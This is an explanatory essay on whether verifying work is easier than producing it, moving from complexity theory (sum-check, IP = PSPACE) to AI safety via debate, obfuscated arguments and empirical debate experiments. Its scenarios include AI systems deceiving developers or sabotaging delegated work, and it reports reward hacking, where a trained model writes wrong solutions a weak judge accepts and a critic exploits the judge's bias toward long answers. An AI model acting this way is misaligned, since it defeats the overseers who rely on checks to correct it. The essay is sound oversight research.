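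Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI safety, made a more formal objection. P and NP are classes of questions, and their definitions don't specify what kind of proof a checker must accept. If a program can find a proof whenever the answer to a question is yes, a checker could ignore any proof it receives and run that program itself. So if we fix the question and choose the best kind of proof, checking is never harder than producing.

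Wentworth's example avoids this because the producer chooses the question. Like a sudoku designer who starts from a completed grid, the programmer can pick a case with a known answer. Showing that a *given* program halts is much harder, and if someone succeeds, anyone can check the result using a log of the program's run.

Wentworth answered that rejecting doubtful cases only works if the producer isn't trying to deceive the judge. An adversary will look for work that is wrong but doesn't look doubtful, so the judge has no reason to ask for another attempt. Christiano expected that someone else could usually point out the trick, and that the judge would then see the problem. The dispute depends on what kind of mistake the adversary can hide and who is looking for it.

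### One flaw or none

Suppose a login page gives full access to anyone who enters one 20-character name. With 95 characters on the keyboard, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible names. Someone who knows the name can type it in and prove within seconds that the page is insecure. A claim that the page is secure covers every name, and trying names at random would almost certainly never find the one that works.

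The claim that some input makes a program fail therefore has a short witness, but the claim that no input does often has no known short witness. The second claim is in coNP if each input is short and easy to test. Some claims about every input do have short proofs, and a programmer who plans for this can supply one for Lean to check. A judge could then reject any software that comes without a proof, as in Christiano's example with the sand. Some websites similarly let visitors format comments with a few simple symbols instead of accepting arbitrary web code and trying to check that it is harmless.

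Christiano thinks that when checking seems hard, it is usually because finding one flaw is easier than ruling out every flaw. An attacker can concentrate on one hidden weakness, while a defender has to cover the whole program. But a claimed weakness is easy to check, and AI systems can do the searching. He looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

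Wentworth replied that if some flaws were too hard for people to recognise, we would mostly fail to notice them, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The reply is less convincing for software, because an attacker can demonstrate a weakness by breaking into the system even if nobody follows the explanation. It is stronger for flaws in arguments or plans, which nobody can test so directly.

Confirming flaws in a program is also different from confirming that none are left. People may keep fixing the flaws an AI system reports without ever reaching a program they can trust. A report of no further flaws is reassuring only if the system would have found and reported any that remained.

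Other claims alternate between "some" and "every". For example, White can win from a chess position if there is some move such that, for every reply, there is some further move, and so on until checkmate. One participant in the discussion compared this to judging whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. Finding one good move or one bad reply isn't enough to settle such a question.

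### Handing work to an AI system

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to their differing views of how easy checking is in everyday life. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, he has often had a sore neck at a desk without noticing that his chair and screen put his head at an awkward angle. Companies have little reason to fix problems that customers don't notice. He expects problems to go unnoticed in the same way if people ask AI systems to work out how to make AI safe.

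Several commenters disagreed with Wentworth. One said they could easily tell that a bottle is watertight or that a grinder grinds pepper, but couldn't make either. Another objected that Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy, when the slogan says only that checking is *easier than producing*. Someone who overlooks a fault in a fridge would still end up with a much worse one if they had to build it themselves. Some also doubted that Wentworth had described Christiano's view correctly.

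The distinction between "easy" and "easier" is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about AI. A check that takes a tenth as much effort as doing the work is no use if it misses the one fault that matters. Wentworth says his argument needs only one important property to be hard to check, if people can't survive without it. His examples include whether a system is deceiving its developers and whether it is building another AI system.

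Christiano argues that checks on delegated work don't have to catch everything, just as fraud can be worth deterring even when much of it succeeds. Suppose a check catches each attempt at sabotage 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, a system that tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once. That is very useful if developers can survive the attempts they miss and stop using the system once they catch one, but much less so if a single success could cause a catastrophe. So the two positions differ partly about how quickly an undetected failure becomes irreversible, which no theorem about checking can settle.

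### Problems that nobody has defined

Asked about P versus NP in the same discussion, Wentworth said that most real-world problems are outside NP. He couldn't write a program that recognises the best fridge for his long-term values, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because neither what he says he wants nor what he buys matches those values exactly. A proof that one fridge was best wouldn't help either, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

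A commenter objected that choosing a fridge isn't outside NP in the sense that complexity theorists use. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is a precise problem that is probably outside NP. We can do it by trying every assignment, but this takes too long. For the fridge, nobody can describe a procedure that would work even with unlimited time. If someone could write a fast program to score fridges, a computer could easily choose one by scoring the few dozen that a shop sells.

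This objection seems right, and it also applies to some of Wentworth's other examples. In one, 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. After a failure, a worker may lack the information to tell whose part was faulty, and more computing power wouldn't provide it. In another, he hires a contractor to write code and would like to verify it formally, but describing exactly what he wants could take as much work as writing the code. We can use complexity theory to measure how hard a standard is to apply, but someone has to supply the standard first.

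### Questioning an untrusted prover

When the standard is precise, a weak checker can verify far more by asking questions than by reading a fixed proof. In an interactive proof, the checker questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may give false answers. The checker chooses some questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

The sum-check protocol, which Fortnow devised with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, can verify how many solutions a formula has. It relies on arithmetization, which translates logic into arithmetic, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. This turns F, the formula with four clauses and four solutions, into a polynomial p. When every variable is 0 or 1, p is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so adding up p over all eight assignments counts the solutions.

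The first round goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 4. It sends the polynomial s(x₁) = 3 − 2x₁, which it says is what remains after adding up p over the four settings of x₂ and x₃.
2. The checker calculates s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 1 = 4, which matches the claim.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and calculates s(10) = −17. The prover must now show that when x₁ is 10, p adds up to −17 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃.

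In two more rounds, the checker replaces x₂ and x₃ with random numbers in the same way. That leaves a claim about the value of p at a single point, which the checker can test in one pass through the formula.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that F has five solutions. It can't send 3 − 2x₁, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to only 4. It might send 3 − x₁ instead, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. At x₁ = 10 this gives −7 instead of −17, so the prover has to defend another false claim. The two polynomials agree only at 0, so the checker would miss the lie only if it picked 0.

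In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) uses this fact to show that, with N variables and random numbers drawn from q possibilities, a lie survives every round with probability at most

> N · d / q.

For F, N is 3, and d is 4 because each variable appears in four clauses. If q is a prime of about a billion and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by q, a lie would succeed at most about once in 80 million attempts. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a bound of the same form.

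For a formula with 100 variables, the checker needs only 100 rounds, although the prover may have to add up about 10³⁰ values. If the total is zero, the checker has verified that the formula has no solutions, even though nobody knows a short written proof for such claims in general.

Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class, PSPACE, includes deciding who wins many games of limited length. A player can force a win in such a game if there is some move such that, for every reply, there is some next move, and so on until the player wins. Shamir's theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker.

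The method doesn't work when part of the standard is a person's judgement. At the end of the example, the checker had to evaluate p at numbers such as 10, not just at 0 and 1. A person can say whether a contract is fair, but not what the verdict would be if "the contract has a cancellation clause" were 10 instead of true or false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) stress in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE can fail when a computation consults a black box, and human judgement is such a black box.

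### From demonstration to debate

A second prover can solve this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, with the winner's gain equal to the loser's loss. To see how much this could add, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time program and compared several ways to train a system:

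| What the person does | What training can reach with perfect play | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the answer | Whatever the person can work out | P |
| Judges an answer | "Some answer passes" | NP |
| Judges an answer and one reply | "Some answer survives every reply" | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Judges a debate with polynomially many turns | "Some" and "every" alternating throughout | PSPACE |

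A simple check can't confirm that an option is the best of many, but allowing even one reply helps. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, Alice wins only by naming the best one, because otherwise Bob would name a better one. Alice might then object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob might point to an express service. The judge follows a single line of argument and never sees all the considerations.

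Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and might claim 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 10, so he challenges that figure. Alice then splits the upper half in the same way, and they continue until she has to defend the claim that a single number, say 91, is prime. The judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13. This takes at most seven splits, and for all numbers of up to 1,000 bits it takes at most 1,000. The judge only has to check that the splits add up and test one number.

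Unlike the sum-check protocol, this debate would still work if only a person could answer the final question, such as whether a sentence is misleading. The judge also doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. For a computation with s logic gates, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits, most of which give the location of the disputed step. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

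Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as an empirical question. In a small experiment, a classifier had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, though words can mislead in ways that pixels can't.

### Hubinger's classification

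The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). Some of them use amplification, in which a person answers a question with help from an AI system that is learning to imitate the person's assisted answers. If training succeeds perfectly, the system behaves like a person who can delegate parts of a question to copies of themselves, which can delegate further. In market making, one system predicts the person's final answer and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

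| Proposal | Class it can reach | Problems in that class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Market making | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | "Yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | Solvable by any program that always halts |

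Pointers let people and systems refer to texts far too long to read in full. In recursive reward modelling, the person judges a system's work with help from other trained systems. Hubinger proved only that each proposal can reach at least the class shown, and later raised this lower bound to EXP for amplification without pointers. Even the class in the last row doesn't include the halting problem, which no program can solve.

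The table shows what each proposal could achieve under ideal assumptions, not how well it would work in practice. Hubinger assumes that training produces a perfect system, however much computation that requires, and that the person never makes a mistake on problems in P. A proposal "reaches" a class if the perfect system's answers are always right. The person may still be unable to check those answers, or to tell whether training has produced the perfect system.

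One commenter objected that if no real machine can solve problems outside P, then none can play these games perfectly, so proofs about perfect play don't show that real systems are safe. Another replied that the classes are only an analogy, because complexity theory ignores the limits that matter most to people. A person can solve a SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Both comments seem right. The table shows that a weak judge needn't limit what a perfectly trained system can do, but it gives no reason to expect more from a real system trained by market making than from one trained by debate.

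### When the honest side can't find the flaw

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range to challenge. Beth Barnes showed in 2020 that debaters with limited computing power may not know which part of an argument to challenge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

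The 270-digit number that Weis factored is an example. Before anyone knew its factors, Bob could have used a fast test to show that it was not prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. She divides the range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. He would have to guess correctly about 450 times in a row to reach the divisor. Alice does not need to know where it is either, so she can make this argument without difficult work.

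Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by having the debaters argue about the steps of a procedure that both can carry out. In the example, the procedure could be the fast test, which Bob could run himself to find where Alice went wrong. If the procedure takes T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more, roughly T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. But the debaters must be able to write out an argument detailed enough for careful people to check in full, even though the judge sees only a small part. For a large piece of software, that could mean documenting why every line is correct.

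*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that lets debaters break questions down again. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then has to choose a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose she divides the range of possible divisors into 1,000 parts and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. Exactly one claim is false, but Alice doesn't know which, so she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong. Bob wins if neither debater can find a flaw.

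This rule can also defeat an honest Alice. If an argument needs all of 1,000 independent claims to be true and Bob gives each one 99.9%, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice may be unable to prove that 99.9% is too low for any particular claim. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if she can find a "stable" argument, one that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct, which limits the method's usefulness but doesn't help a dishonest debater. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in how the original main theorem defined stability.

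*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 do, a single wrongly counted paper could decide the outcome, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

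If Alice has to divide her claims three times in this way, Bob has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch her about 99% of the time, while checking everything would mean judging nearly a million claims. But with ten levels, Bob's chance could fall to one in a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It makes honest play best on every question, whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate protects against dishonesty only on average, and Bob's winning strategy in it may depend on Alice's.

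Stability also makes a second debater less necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show how a judge can check a single untrusted prover using few human judgements, if changing a small fraction of the judgements behind a result would never change it. When a result depends on every judgement being right, a weak judge must check them all.

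### How well do people and models judge debates?

All these theorems assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for an assigned answer, which could be wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

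Debate evidently helped, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so these judges were still far less reliable than those in the theorems. Combining several people's votes and giving some more weight worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

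Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, another copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic reduced how often the judge approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

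Debate can also change what a model learns. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted, so its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak through many more training steps. Developers without the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

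However, this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the critic, it will probably learn to exploit the judge. But a 150-word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real flaws.
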